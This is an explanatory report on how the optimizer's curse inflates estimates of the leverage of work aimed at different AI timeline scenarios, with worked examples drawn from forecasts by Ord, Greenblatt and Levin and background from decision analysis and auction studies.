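# The optimizer's curse in estimates of leverage across AI risk scenarios

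## What leverage means and how it is used to choose among AI scenarios

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the option with the highest estimate to turn out worse than estimated. It affects anyone who picks the largest of several uncertain estimates, as people who plan for advanced AI often do. Nobody knows when AI systems will become able to transform the world, and researchers and funders who want that change to go well cannot prepare equally for every possibility. Many therefore ask how likely each possible future is and how much good their own effort would do in it, though their answer to the second question is usually a rough guess.

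In this report, a scenario is one of several ways AI development could go. Most of the debate sorts scenarios by date. Typical examples come from *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In the note's three scenarios, companies fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

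Leverage is how much a given effort would improve the outcome if a particular scenario came about, regardless of how likely that scenario is. It depends on both the effort and the scenario. For example, a programme that teaches high-school students about AI risk has little leverage if the decisive year is 2027, but possibly a lot if it is 2045. True leverage is the figure an analyst with all the relevant evidence would assign. Nobody has all that evidence, so planners work with estimates.

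The rule for combining the two quantities is ordinary expected value. If scenario *i* has probability p_i and leverage L_i, then

value of preparing for scenario *i* = p_i × L_i

A scenario with a 10% chance and a leverage of 6 scores 0.6, and so beats a scenario with a 50% chance and a leverage of 1, which scores 0.5. To compare many scenarios at once, planners divide each product by the sum of all the products. The result is the scenario's leverage-weighted share:

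share of scenario *i* = (p_i × L_i) / (p_1 × L_1 + p_2 × L_2 + … + p_n × L_n)

The units of leverage do not matter here, because doubling every L_i leaves the shares unchanged. The rule makes the simplifying assumption that effort aimed at one scenario is useless in the others, which is rarely quite true.

### Why leverage might differ between scenarios

In *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 Forethought essay, the philosopher Toby Ord argues for planning across the whole range of dates because well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to plan around a single year. His own forecast is for "transformative AI", which he defines loosely as AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting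 powerful AI early, had a wide spread when Ord wrote. By Ord's reading, Kokotajlo put 28% on the current US presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that and 24% on everything later. A planner who considered only the most likely term would ignore 65% of the probability.

Ord favours giving some extra weight to scenarios where transformative AI arrives early, because the world is least prepared for them, and he thinks governments give them too little. But he worries that specialists in AI risk may already have gone beyond hedging against early arrival to betting on it, and so neglect projects that need five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field or training students. His example is a book that takes about five years to have an effect. He sees a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives first, so the book still has 80% of the value it would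 otherwise have had.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that he accepted many of Ord's points but still thought most people should focus on short timelines, meaning scenarios in which powerful AI arrives within a few years. His reasoning was based partly on probability, as he gave about a 25% chance of full automation of AI research and development within two and a half years, and 50% within five. His other reason was leverage, for which he had three main arguments.

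One factor that affects leverage is neglectedness. If AI arrives late, many more people, including world leaders, will be working on the problem by then, so each additional person will matter less. Another factor is tractability, or how easily effort turns into results. If AI arrives soon, people can aim their work precisely because they already know roughly which companies will build it, with what techniques and under which governments. Ord's own description of 2035 supports this point, since he says the leading companies, the technology and the politics could all have changed by then.

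The third argument concerns the level of risk. Greenblatt thinks early scenarios are more dangerous and that most kinds of work achieve more where there is more danger to remove, though he says this depends on his views about which kinds of work are best. The argument could also fail if a scenario is so dangerous that little anyone does will help. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, says he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027. If that is right, most of the leverage in the earliest scenario comes from delaying it, and other kinds of preparation may have much less.

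Greenblatt added that work aimed at short timelines stays fairly useful if AI arrives late, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI arrives early. If he is right, the simple rule of multiplying probability by leverage somewhat undervalues preparation for early scenarios.

Ord and Greenblatt agree on the rule but differ over the inputs. Ord accepts that AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, and that in some cases this outweighs the risk of finishing the work too late. He gives a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, so work aimed at those five years comes out ahead only if its leverage is more than four times that of work aimed at everything later. With Greenblatt's 50%, any advantage in leverage is enough, though the comparison is loose because the two forecasts concern different milestones. Not everyone accepts that leverage is lower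 if AI comes later, since longer timelines also give people more years to gather money, staff and understanding. Greenblatt had some sympathy for the view that efforts to improve the long-run future, as distinct from preventing disaster, have more leverage if AI comes late.

All of these arguments give a direction, and none of them gives a size. To use the rule, somebody has to supply numbers.

### A worked example

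Trevor Levin's *Timelines to what?*, a 2026 post in Multiplier, the newsletter of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, starts from "decision importance" instead of the date at which AI reaches some level of ability. Decision importance is how the decisions that will most affect the outcome are spread over time. Some of these decisions come before the milestones that forecasters track, but many come after, so the spread is later than a forecast of capabilities alone would imply. Levin cites Greenblatt for a 25% chance of full automation of AI research by September 2028, yet Greenblatt endorsed placing only about 15% of decision importance before 2029, with 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and the remaining 40% later. These percentages replace p_i in the rule.

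Levin then assigns a leverage multiplier of 3 to work on the years before 2029, 1 to work on 2029 to 2036, and one third to work on the years after 2036.

| Period | Decision importance | Leverage multiplier | Product | Leverage-weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

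Dividing each product by their total, 103.3, gives the last column. The period with the least decision importance now has the largest share, and the period with the most has the smallest. This happens because leverage falls by a factor of nine from the first period to the last, while decision importance rises by a factor of only about 2.7.

Levin asks whether someone should spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy or go straight into an entry-level job. He assumes that the degree makes each later year of work 40% more effective, and that this benefit disappears after 2036. The options tie if he uses only a single median date, the end of 2033, because seven years of ordinary work equal five years at 1.4 times the effect. The degree comes out ahead when he weights the years by decision importance, but the job does when he also accounts for leverage.

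A simplified version of the sum, which counts work in each period in proportion to that period's weight, shows roughly how much the result depends on the multiplier of 3. It omits the years after 2036, which are the same either way. Without leverage, the job scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 and the degree scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63. With leverage, the job scores 45 + 25 + 20 = 90 and the degree stays at 63. The two break even at a multiplier of 1.2 for the years before 2029, so on these assumptions the degree scores higher if work in those years has less than 1.2 times the leverage of work in the early 2030s.

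So it matters where the 3 came from. Levin crudely adapted his multipliers from the median answers to a 2024 survey that Coefficient Giving ran among its own staff, which asked a slightly different question from the one he needed answered. "Quite possibly these are totally wrong," he writes. He kept them because the arguments for larger ratios seemed to him about as good as the arguments for smaller ones. That is a reason to think the numbers are not biased in a known direction, but it does not indicate how far off they might be.

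The two columns are also hard to keep apart. Someone might rate decisions before 2029 as especially important because few people are ready to make them well. A multiplier of 3 would then count neglectedness a second time. Levin's definitions separate the importance of a decision from a person's ability to influence it, but people who answer from intuition may not.

### Why errors in leverage are best treated as factors

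Levin's multipliers are more naturally described as wrong by a factor than by a fixed amount, so that each estimate could be, say, three times too high or three times too low. Someone who guesses one third means that the right figure might be a ninth, or might be one. If the multipliers were instead typically wrong by 2 in either direction, the 3 could be anything from 1 to 5, which is plausible, but the one third could be anything from about −1.7 to 2.3. A negative leverage would mean that the effort does harm, and although some efforts do backfire, that is not the doubt people have in mind when they guess one third.

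Leverage is usually estimated by multiplying several guesses together, so errors in those guesses multiply too. This is another reason to treat the error in a leverage estimate as multiplicative. In Forethought's framework, for instance, the value of reducing the risk of an AI takeover equals the reduction in that risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. An analyst who overestimates both terms by 50% gets a value 2.25 times too high.

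Logarithms turn factors into distances. The natural logarithms of 3, 1 and 1/3 are about 1.1, 0 and −1.1, so Levin's multipliers are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The rule becomes a sum, log p_i + log L_i, and an estimate can be written as

log (estimated leverage) = log (true leverage) + error

On a logarithmic scale, overestimating by a factor of three and underestimating by a factor of three are errors of equal size in opposite directions, so they average to zero. But the average of the two estimates themselves is about 1.7 times the true value (the average of 3 and 1/3). An analyst whose errors balance on the logarithmic scale will therefore still overstate leverage somewhat on average.

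The standard deviation measures how widely a set of values spreads around its average. When the values follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of the average and about 95% within two. If errors in log leverage have a standard deviation of 1.1, then roughly two thirds of estimates fall within a factor of three of the truth, and about 95% fall within a factor of nine.

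A prior is a belief about how leverage is distributed across scenarios, held before seeing a particular estimate. Someone might believe, before hearing any argument about 2027, that leverage seldom differs between scenarios by more than a factor of two or three. That person should be suspicious of the ninefold gap in Levin's table and could respond with shrinkage, which moves an estimate toward a central value.

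### Forecasts since November 2026

High leverage and low probability need not go together, although Levin's example gives its largest multiplier to its least probable period. Forecasters raised their probabilities for the early scenarios during 2026. In April, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt raised his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%, and warned that his guesses were unstable. In August, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project said their dates had become only slightly earlier.

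A larger shift followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Roughly, they mean the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human team in the world. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually every task would arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo,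 the most bullish of the group, had given only a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

Others changed their forecasts less. Mowshowitz puts the chance of the superhuman researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and wants plans that work whether or not it does. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had earlier expected superintelligence to be most of a decade away, now expects it by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks forecasters are overreacting. He argues that METR's findings concern the automation of AI research and do not show that such automation leads quickly to AI that beats experts in every field. He also suspects that extra computing power for experiments explains about as much of Anthropic's acceleration as AI assistance does.

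The dispute affects how much the leverage guess matters. Suppose, for illustration, that someone raises decision importance before 2029 from 15% to 50% and scales the other periods down in proportion, to about 15%, 12% and 24%. With Levin's multipliers, the early period's share rises from 44% to 81%, and it would rank first even if its leverage were half that of every other period. At the original 15%, with Levin's other multipliers unchanged, it ranks first only if its own multiplier is above about 1.7. Decision importance lags behind capability, as Greenblatt's figures show, so even a reader who accepts the November forecasts in full might not go as high as 50%. For a reader who sides with Tadepalli and stays near 15%, the early period's first place still depends on a multiplier adapted from a 2024 staff survey.

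## Why the highest of several uncertain estimates tends to be too high

Levin had no reason to think that his multiplier of 3 for the years before 2029 was more likely to be too high than too low, which would be somewhat reassuring to a planner who needed only that number. But the rule compares several numbers and puts the largest product first, and an estimate can rank first either because the true value is high or because the estimate is too high. Choosing the largest therefore favours estimates with upward errors, even if the people who made them have no tendency to exaggerate.

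Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and proved that it is general. They argued that decision analysts, who estimate the value of an organisation's options and recommend the one with the highest estimate, had not appreciated the problem.

### The proof

Suppose there are n options. Option i has a true value μ_i, which an analyst with unlimited time and money would calculate, and an estimated value V_i, which comes from a limited study. The estimates are unbiased, meaning that if the analyst repeated the study many times, with new errors each time, the estimates of each option would average to its true value.

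Here, the chosen option is the one with the highest estimate, and the best option is the one with the highest true value. They may be different options. Disappointment is the amount by which the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the proof in three steps.

1. No option is truly worth more than the best one, so replacing μ_chosen with μ_best cannot make the gap larger:

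   V_chosen − μ_chosen ≥ V_chosen − μ_best

2. No option has a higher estimate than the chosen one, so replacing V_chosen with V_best cannot make the gap larger either:

   V_chosen − μ_best ≥ V_best − μ_best

3. Now average over all the errors the analyst might have made. The true values alone determine which option is best, so its estimate is right on average and the last expression averages zero. Disappointment is always at least as large as that expression, so its average cannot be below zero.

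Average disappointment is above zero if there is any chance that another option's estimate will exceed the truly best option's. This holds even if the errors don't follow a bell curve, differ in size between options or depend on each other.

The estimate for the chosen option can be too high on average even if every estimate is unbiased. An unbiased estimate is right on average for an option named in advance, but the chosen option is picked because its estimate is the highest, and an option is more likely to rank highest when its estimate is too high.

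*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) gives a shorter argument in a study of companies that test several versions of a product and launch the one that scores highest. The maximum is a convex function, so by Jensen's inequality the average of the highest estimate is at least the highest of the estimates' averages. If the estimates are unbiased, their averages are the true values, so the highest estimate is on average at least as high as the highest true value.

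This argument concerns the gap between the highest estimate and the true value of the best option. Disappointment is the gap between that estimate and the true value of the chosen option. It equals the first gap plus what Berman and colleagues call regret, the value lost by not choosing the best option. Suppose the best option is worth 10, and an analyst instead chooses one with an estimate of 12 and a true value of 9. The estimate is 2 higher than the best option's value, the regret is 1, and the disappointment is 3.

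A planner can be disappointed without having chosen badly. If all the options are worth the same, regret is zero whichever one the planner picks, but the highest estimate is still too high.

### How large the effect is

Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options that are all truly worth zero. The errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations. It is 0.56 with two options, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten. With thirty it is about 2, according to Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, as quoted in Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011). Each extra option adds another chance of a very optimistic error, but the expected disappointment grows more slowly as the list gets longer.

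Options are rarely worth exactly the same, so Smith and Winkler also spaced the three true values evenly and measured how disappointment changed as the gap grew. Their first results were wrong because of an error in their simulation. After a reader pointed out the problem, they reported the error and published new figures in a *Correction to* the paper (Smith and Winkler, 2007). The old figures still circulate, including in Ben-Haim's notes.

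| True lead of the best option, in standard deviations of the error | Chance of choosing the best option | Disappointment as first published | Corrected disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

With a lead of one standard deviation, average disappointment is about 0.54, more than twice the 0.22 reported in the 2006 paper. Smith and Winkler do not describe the error in detail, but the old figures closely match the gap between the highest estimate and the best option's true value. That gap leaves out regret, the difference in true value between the best option and the chosen one, which averages about 0.32 in this case.

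The overestimate tends to be largest when the options' true values are close, because errors then have more influence over which option ranks highest. An option that is truly three standard deviations ahead nearly always ranks highest, whether its own error is upward or downward, so its errors almost cancel out over many repetitions. When the true values are exactly tied, the option with the largest error always ranks highest.

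Fortunately, the effect is largest when the choice of scenario matters least. But an inflated estimate can do harm even if a planner picks the right scenario, because the size of the estimate also determines that scenario's leverage-weighted share and may determine how much effort it gets.

### What this means for leverage

These results carry over to leverage if the errors are multiplicative and average zero on a logarithmic scale. On a base-10 scale, one unit is a factor of ten, or an order of magnitude. Suppose a planner estimates the leverage of five scenarios that, unknown to the planner, all have the same true leverage. If the errors have a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, about two thirds of the estimates will be within a factor of 3.2 of the truth.

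With five options, the top estimate is on average 1.16 standard deviations too high. The standard deviation is 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, so the average error is 1.16 × 0.5 = 0.58, which corresponds to a factor of 10^0.58, or about 3.8. The scenario that seems to have the most leverage has therefore typically been overestimated almost fourfold, even though each estimate was unbiased on the logarithmic scale. The arithmetic mean of the overestimate is higher, about fivefold, because occasional very large errors pull it up.

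The same calculation works for other cases. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives the inflation for equally good options as the size of the error multiplied by the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, where N is the number of options. When the errors are measured on a logarithmic scale, this means the top estimate is typically too high by the error factor raised to the power of that maximum. The table shows how many times too high the top estimate typically is when the scenarios have equal true leverage.

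| Number of scenarios | Expected maximum | Errors of a factor of 2 | Errors of a factor of 3.2 | Errors of a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 14 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.9 | 5.9 | 35 |
| 30 | about 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |

The size of the errors matters more than the number of scenarios. When errors are a factor of 3.2, doubling the number of scenarios from five to ten raises the inflation from a factor of 3.8 to 5.9. With five scenarios, increasing the errors from a factor of 3.2 to a factor of 10 doubles the standard deviation on the logarithmic scale, which squares the inflation, from 3.8 to about 14.

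A longer list of scenarios inflates the top estimate more, but it may also include a scenario with more leverage than any on a shorter list, so the inflation is not a reason to consider fewer scenarios. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) gives a similar example of a university department hiring a professor. The more candidates the department interviews, the better its choice will be, but the more likely that person is to fall short of the department's expectations.

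The highest estimate tends to be less inflated when the scenarios truly differ in leverage. Suppose there are three scenarios and errors are again a factor of 3.2. If all three have equal leverage, the chosen scenario's estimate is typically about 2.7 times too high. This falls to about 1.9 times if each scenario has 3.2 times the leverage of the next, and to about 1.3 times if each has ten times the leverage of the next. A planner who is confident that leverage differs enormously between scenarios therefore has less to worry about, but that confidence has to come from something other than the estimates.

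Levin's multipliers, for example, are 3, 1 and 1/3, a ninefold gap between highest and lowest. If the three true values were equal and estimates were typically off by a factor of three, the highest estimate would on average be about 2.5 times too high and the lowest about 2.5 times too low, a gap of around 6.5-fold. The factor of three is only an assumption, and Levin and others had arguments for expecting more leverage in early scenarios before anyone supplied numbers, so his gap is not necessarily mostly error. But a ninefold gap between rough guesses is weak evidence that the true gap is nearly that large.

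Planners choose the scenario with the highest product of probability and leverage, which may not be the one with the highest leverage estimate. The proof still applies to these products. If the probabilities are right, a leverage estimate that is three times too high makes the product three times too high as well. The comparisons to worry about are those between scenarios whose true products are close.

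### Errors that scenarios share

So far the errors have been independent, but leverage estimates for different scenarios usually share some assumptions. Smith and Winkler show the effect of this with two options of equal value. An analyst is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate each option by a fixed amount, say 1.

If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the analyst chooses one that is. Both are too low the other 25% of the time, so average disappointment is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If the analyst always makes the same error on both options, the chosen estimate is too high half the time and too low half the time, so average disappointment is zero. If the errors always go in opposite directions, the analyst always chooses the estimate that is too high, and average disappointment is 1.

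A planner might overestimate what one more safety researcher can achieve, regardless of when powerful AI arrives. That mistake multiplies every leverage estimate by the same factor, so it changes neither the ranking nor the leverage-weighted shares. The selection effect depends only on the part of the error that differs between scenarios. In the five-scenario example, if half of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is common to all the estimates, the inflation due to selection falls from 3.8 to about 2.6. The common error could still make every estimate too high or too low.

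Some mistaken assumptions raise some estimates relative to others. A planner who overestimates how fast the number of people working on AI risk will grow will underrate late scenarios relative to early ones, while a planner who underestimates that growth will do the opposite. Neglectedness is one of the main reasons people give for thinking leverage varies with dates, so errors of this kind may well be common. They make the selection effect worse than independent errors of the same size would.

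### Regression to the mean

Regression to the mean is the oldest known idea related to the optimizer's curse. It is the tendency of a case picked for an extreme measurement to be less extreme when measured again. The Victorian scientist Francis Galton first described it, and his best-known example was height. *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding* gives an example in which parents and children both average 68.2 inches and the correlation between their heights is 0.5. A parent of 70.2 inches is one standard deviation above average, but the child's predicted height is 69.6 inches, only half a standard deviation above average.

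The effect can mislead people who do not expect it. Doctors who treat patients when symptoms are at their worst will often see an improvement that would have happened without treatment. *Regression toward the mean*, a methods paper for medical researchers, explains that the apparent change arises because the original measurements were a selected group rather than a random one.

*Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition* (Rasmusen, 1992) applied the idea to companies choosing projects. A project can look unusually profitable because it is, or because whoever measured it overestimated its profit, and a high measurement makes both more likely. A second measurement with an independent error would probably be lower than the first. It would still tend to be above the average for all projects, because the high first measurement probably reflected some real profitability.

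Regression to the mean requires a population with an average to fall back toward. It can apply to a single measurement with no choice involved, and it affects unusually low measurements as well as high ones. The optimizer's curse involves a choice but doesn't require a population. Smith and Winkler's proof treats the true values as fixed, so it applies even to options that have nothing in common. But it shows only that the estimates for chosen options are too high on average over many repetitions, not that a particular estimate of 6 is too high, or by how much.

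To judge whether a particular estimate is too high, a planner needs to know something about the population of true values, including the shape of its distribution. Rasmusen shows that when this distribution is lopsided, an estimate somewhat above the average can be too low. He has to rule out such distributions to get his result, but Smith and Winkler's theorem holds without that restriction.

### The winner's curse

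Three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, described the winner's curse in 1971. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, their company had once won everything it bid on in a sale of drilling rights, which strained its budget for a couple of years, and their job was to prevent a repeat. The rights to a tract of land are worth roughly the same to every company, but nobody knows how much oil is there. The companies whose experts guess highest tend to bid highest, so the winner has usually overestimated what the rights are worth.

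Thaler reviews evidence on the winner's curse in auctions of oil leases. In the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. The winner bid at least twice as much as the runner-up on 77% of the tracts, and at least four times as much on 26%. Thaler says this fits the winner's curse but does not prove that anyone behaved irrationally. A later study of 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico found that companies lost an average of about $192,000 per lease. Another analysis of the same sales, with different assumptions about oil prices and interest rates, found that companies made money. Even so, 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have earned more by bidding less.

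A classroom experiment by Max Bazerman and William Samuelson gives clearer evidence, because they knew the true value. They ran 48 auctions in which MBA students bid for jars of coins and other objects, each worth $8. The students' average estimate was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. Selecting the highest bid was enough to make the winners overpay on average, even though the students generally guessed too low.

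The engineers treated differences between bids as ratios, as with leverage. Capen told AAPG Explorer that the team used a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) partly because they saw that pattern in the bids.

In an auction, many people estimate the value of one thing, whereas the optimizer's curse affects one person who estimates many things. The bidders all compete for the same prize, so differences in true value cannot reduce the effect as they do in Smith and Winkler's corrected figures. Arbuzov points out that if the bidders have the same habits of judgement and bid what they think the prize is worth, the winner is the bidder with the largest error.

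Bidders also have rivals. The more there are, the higher a company must bid to win, but the more it will have overestimated if it does win. And the company sees only its own estimate before it bids. A planner comparing scenarios has no rivals and can see every estimate before choosing, so the planner's problem is in principle easier to correct. But planners get less feedback than oil companies, which eventually drill and find out what they bought. At most one AI scenario will come about, and even then nobody will be able to measure exactly how much a given effort improved the outcome.

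### From capital budgeting to decision analysis

The version with one chooser and many options first appeared in corporate finance. In 1974 Keith Brown pointed out that a company that considers many investment projects and accepts only a few will tend to earn less from them than it projected, even if its projections are unbiased across all the projects it considered. Managers had noticed the shortfall but tended to blame people for it. Rasmusen cites a 1987 survey of finance officers at large American companies in which 80% thought that the revenue forecasts in project proposals were too high. Deliberate exaggeration made up 37% of the explanations they gave and inexperience 36%, but by Brown's argument the shortfall can occur without either.

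In 1984, J. Richard Harrison and James March extended the point to decisions in general. They called the difference between what a decision-maker expects and what happens "postdecision surprise", and showed that it tends to be unpleasant when there are many alternatives or a lot of uncertainty. Smith and Winkler drew on both papers and on the 1971 work on oil leases. They added the general theorem and the name. As a remedy, they proposed combining each estimate with a prior before choosing.

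The statistician Andrew Gelman, working with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu, independently reached a similar result, which they published in 2007. As Gelman (2026) recounts in *The optimizer's curse*, they studied decision trees in which a decision-maker learns which of several situations has arisen and then picks the better of two actions. Someone who estimates the value of the whole tree by assuming that each chosen action will be worth as much as estimated gets a figure that is too high, because the estimate used for each branch was selected for being the higher of two. Averaging across branches does not cancel these errors, since they all go in the same direction.

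Smith and Winkler looked at a single choice among many options with different levels of uncertainty, while Gelman and his co-authors looked at many choices between two options. Gelman regards both as cases of one general principle. He thinks Smith and Winkler wrote the better paper and made a stronger case for why the problem matters. By his count, other researchers have cited his own paper, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", three times in almost 20 years.

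## How errors in leverage push probable scenarios down the ranking

Errors in leverage estimates can inflate the estimate for the top-ranked scenario, which is all that Gelman means by the optimizer's curse. They can also cause the wrong scenario to be ranked first.

An inflated leverage estimate can mislead a funder who has picked the right AI scenario. Suppose a funder estimates that work on early AI scenarios has a leverage of 6, when the true figure is 2 and the figure for every other AI scenario is lower still. The funder is right to rank early scenarios first among AI scenarios, but if they compare that 6 with a well-supported 3 for pandemic prevention, in the same units, the money goes to the wrong cause.

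Inflated estimates and wrong choices are also worst under different conditions. Inflation is greatest when the options are equally good, and then no choice can be wrong. In Smith and Winkler's example with three evenly spaced options, wrong choices lose the most value on average when the best option leads by about 0.8 standard deviations of the error. The average loss is then about a third of a standard deviation, and Smith and Winkler give the best option a 66% chance of ranking first. With a larger lead, each mistake loses more value, but mistakes become much rarer.

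### When the highest estimate is still the best pick

Suppose a planner ranks scenarios by leverage alone, using equally reliable estimates. The planner had no reason beforehand to expect more leverage in one scenario than in another, so all the scenarios share one prior. The highest estimate is probably too high, so the planner should correct it. But the same correction applies to every scenario and keeps them in the same order. Estimates of 9, 4 and 1, for example, might become 3, 2 and 1.

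*Invidious Comparisons* (Gu and Koenker 2020) traces this result to a 1950 paper by the statistician Bahadur, who showed that if the errors are equal and follow a bell curve, no impartial rule does better on average than picking the option with the highest estimate. That includes the rule some people prefer, which is to test whether the top options differ significantly and spread the choice over several if they don't. Gu and Koenker add that, with equal errors, ranking options by their expected true value gives the same order as ranking them by their chance of being among the best, whatever the shape of the prior.

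The best available pick can still be a poor one. If true values vary as much as the errors do, and someone selects the top tenth of a long list by estimated value, slightly more than half of the selected options are not truly in the top tenth. In Gu and Koenker's calculations, the figure is still about 30% when the variance of the true values is five times that of the errors. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a donor choosing among thirty charities whose true effects were spread twice as widely as the errors. The top charity's estimate was typically about 25% too high, but that charity was the best in a narrow majority of runs, and the donor should still choose it.

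Planners who rank AI scenarios by probability times leverage cannot rely on this argument, because some of their leverage estimates are probably much less accurate than others.

### When a leverage guess outweighs a probability

The numbers in the following calculation are illustrative. One scenario has a probability of 0.5 and a leverage of 1, and the planner knows both exactly. Five other scenarios each have a probability of 0.1 and a true leverage of 2.5. The planner knows their probabilities but has to guess their leverage, with independent errors of half an order of magnitude (a factor of 3.2).

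The probable scenario is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and each rival is worth 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25. A rival outranks the probable scenario only if the planner guesses the rival's leverage at more than 5, twice the true figure.

1. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of two is 0.301. Errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the guess has to be 0.301 / 0.5 = 0.602 standard deviations too high.
2. About 27% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so each rival has a 27% chance of outranking the probable scenario.
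3. The chance that none of the five does so is 0.73 multiplied by itself five times, or about 20%. Some rival therefore outranks the probable scenario about 80% of the time.

The highest of five such guesses is typically about 3.8 times the true value, so the leading rival appears to be worth about 0.95 when it is really worth 0.25. It therefore usually ranks above the probable scenario, which is worth 0.5. A planner who always prepares for the top-ranked scenario gets an average value of about 0.30, which is 40% less than the 0.5 available.

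A planner who ranked scenarios by leverage alone would also make mistakes, but would have no other information. Here the planner knows that one scenario is five times as probable as any other, and so would expect it to have the highest product before guessing at leverage. The six products therefore do not share a prior. But the simple rule gives a guessed factor of six as much influence as a known one, so a bad guess about leverage can cancel what the planner knows about probability.

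The 80% figure depends on the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the others alone.

| Version of the example | Chance that some rival outranks the probable scenario |
|---|---|
| As described | 80% |
| Errors of a factor of 1.5 | 20% |
| Errors of a factor of 2 | 58% |
| Errors of a factor of 10 | 91% |
| One rival instead of five | 27% |
| Half of the error variance common to all five rivals | 60% |
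| The probable scenario's leverage is equally uncertain | 68% |
| Guesses average to the true leverage on the ordinary scale | 47% |

The size of the errors has the largest effect on the ranking, as it did on inflation. If planners can estimate leverage to within a factor of 1.5, the probable scenario usually still ranks first. If they are also unsure about the probable scenario's leverage, overestimating it sometimes keeps that scenario first.

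Guesses whose errors balance on a logarithmic scale are still too high on average. With errors of this size, they average 1.94 times the true leverage, so the planner in the last row divides every rival's figure by 1.94.

The example also assumes that preparing for one rival does nothing for the other four. If the same work helped equally in all five, they would amount to a single scenario with a probability of 0.5 and a leverage of 2.5. Its value would be 1.25, and it should rank first. Scenarios that differ by only a year or two may well require much the same work, so a planner who splits the future too finely can rank each of them low when the group as a whole should rank high.

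### Larger errors for unfamiliar scenarios

Planners understand some scenarios much better than others, and their estimates for the unfamiliar ones have larger errors, so those estimates are more likely to be extreme. Suppose ten scenarios are all worth the same, but guesses are typically off by a factor of 2 for the five familiar ones and by a factor of 10 for the five unfamiliar ones. An unfamiliar scenario then ranks first about 88% of the time. Unfamiliar scenarios rank last just as often, but planners act on the top of the list. In titotal's simulations, speculative charities also crowd the top of the ranking when they compete with well-studied ones.

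Henderson and Newton (2013), in *Making the cut*, describe the problem in genetics, where researchers rank large numbers of variants by their estimated effect on a disease. This ranking puts too many variants with large errors at the top. Ranking by statistical significance instead favours variants with small errors too much. So does ranking by expected true value, if the aim is to list as many of the largest true effects as possible.

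The right ranking therefore depends on its purpose. *Making the cut* is about finding the top items, whereas *Prior Distributions for Ranking Problems* (2016) focuses on maximising the average true value of the items selected, which calls for ranking by expected true value. A planner about to commit effort usually wants to maximise average true value, and has good reason to prefer a well-understood scenario when the raw estimates are close. Someone choosing scenarios to research further may want to keep more of the uncertain ones.

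A ranking can also penalise uncertainty too heavily. In an example from Gu and Koenker, 5% of the options have a true value of 5, and the rest are worth either 0.5 or −1. Ranking options by the chance that they are worth more than zero finds only 39% of the best ones, while ranking them by the chance that they belong in the top 5% finds 69%. The first method favours options that are almost certainly a little better than zero, even when the evidence shows that they cannot be very good. A planner who ranks scenarios by how likely they are to have any leverage at all could make the same mistake.

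Either early or late AI scenarios could have the larger errors. Full automation of AI research within two years would be unprecedented, so guesses about what anyone could achieve in that time may be poor. But planners know far more about the conditions in an early scenario than about those in 2045, which is part of Greenblatt's case for working on early scenarios. If guesses about late scenarios are worse, the crowding effect could favour late scenarios.

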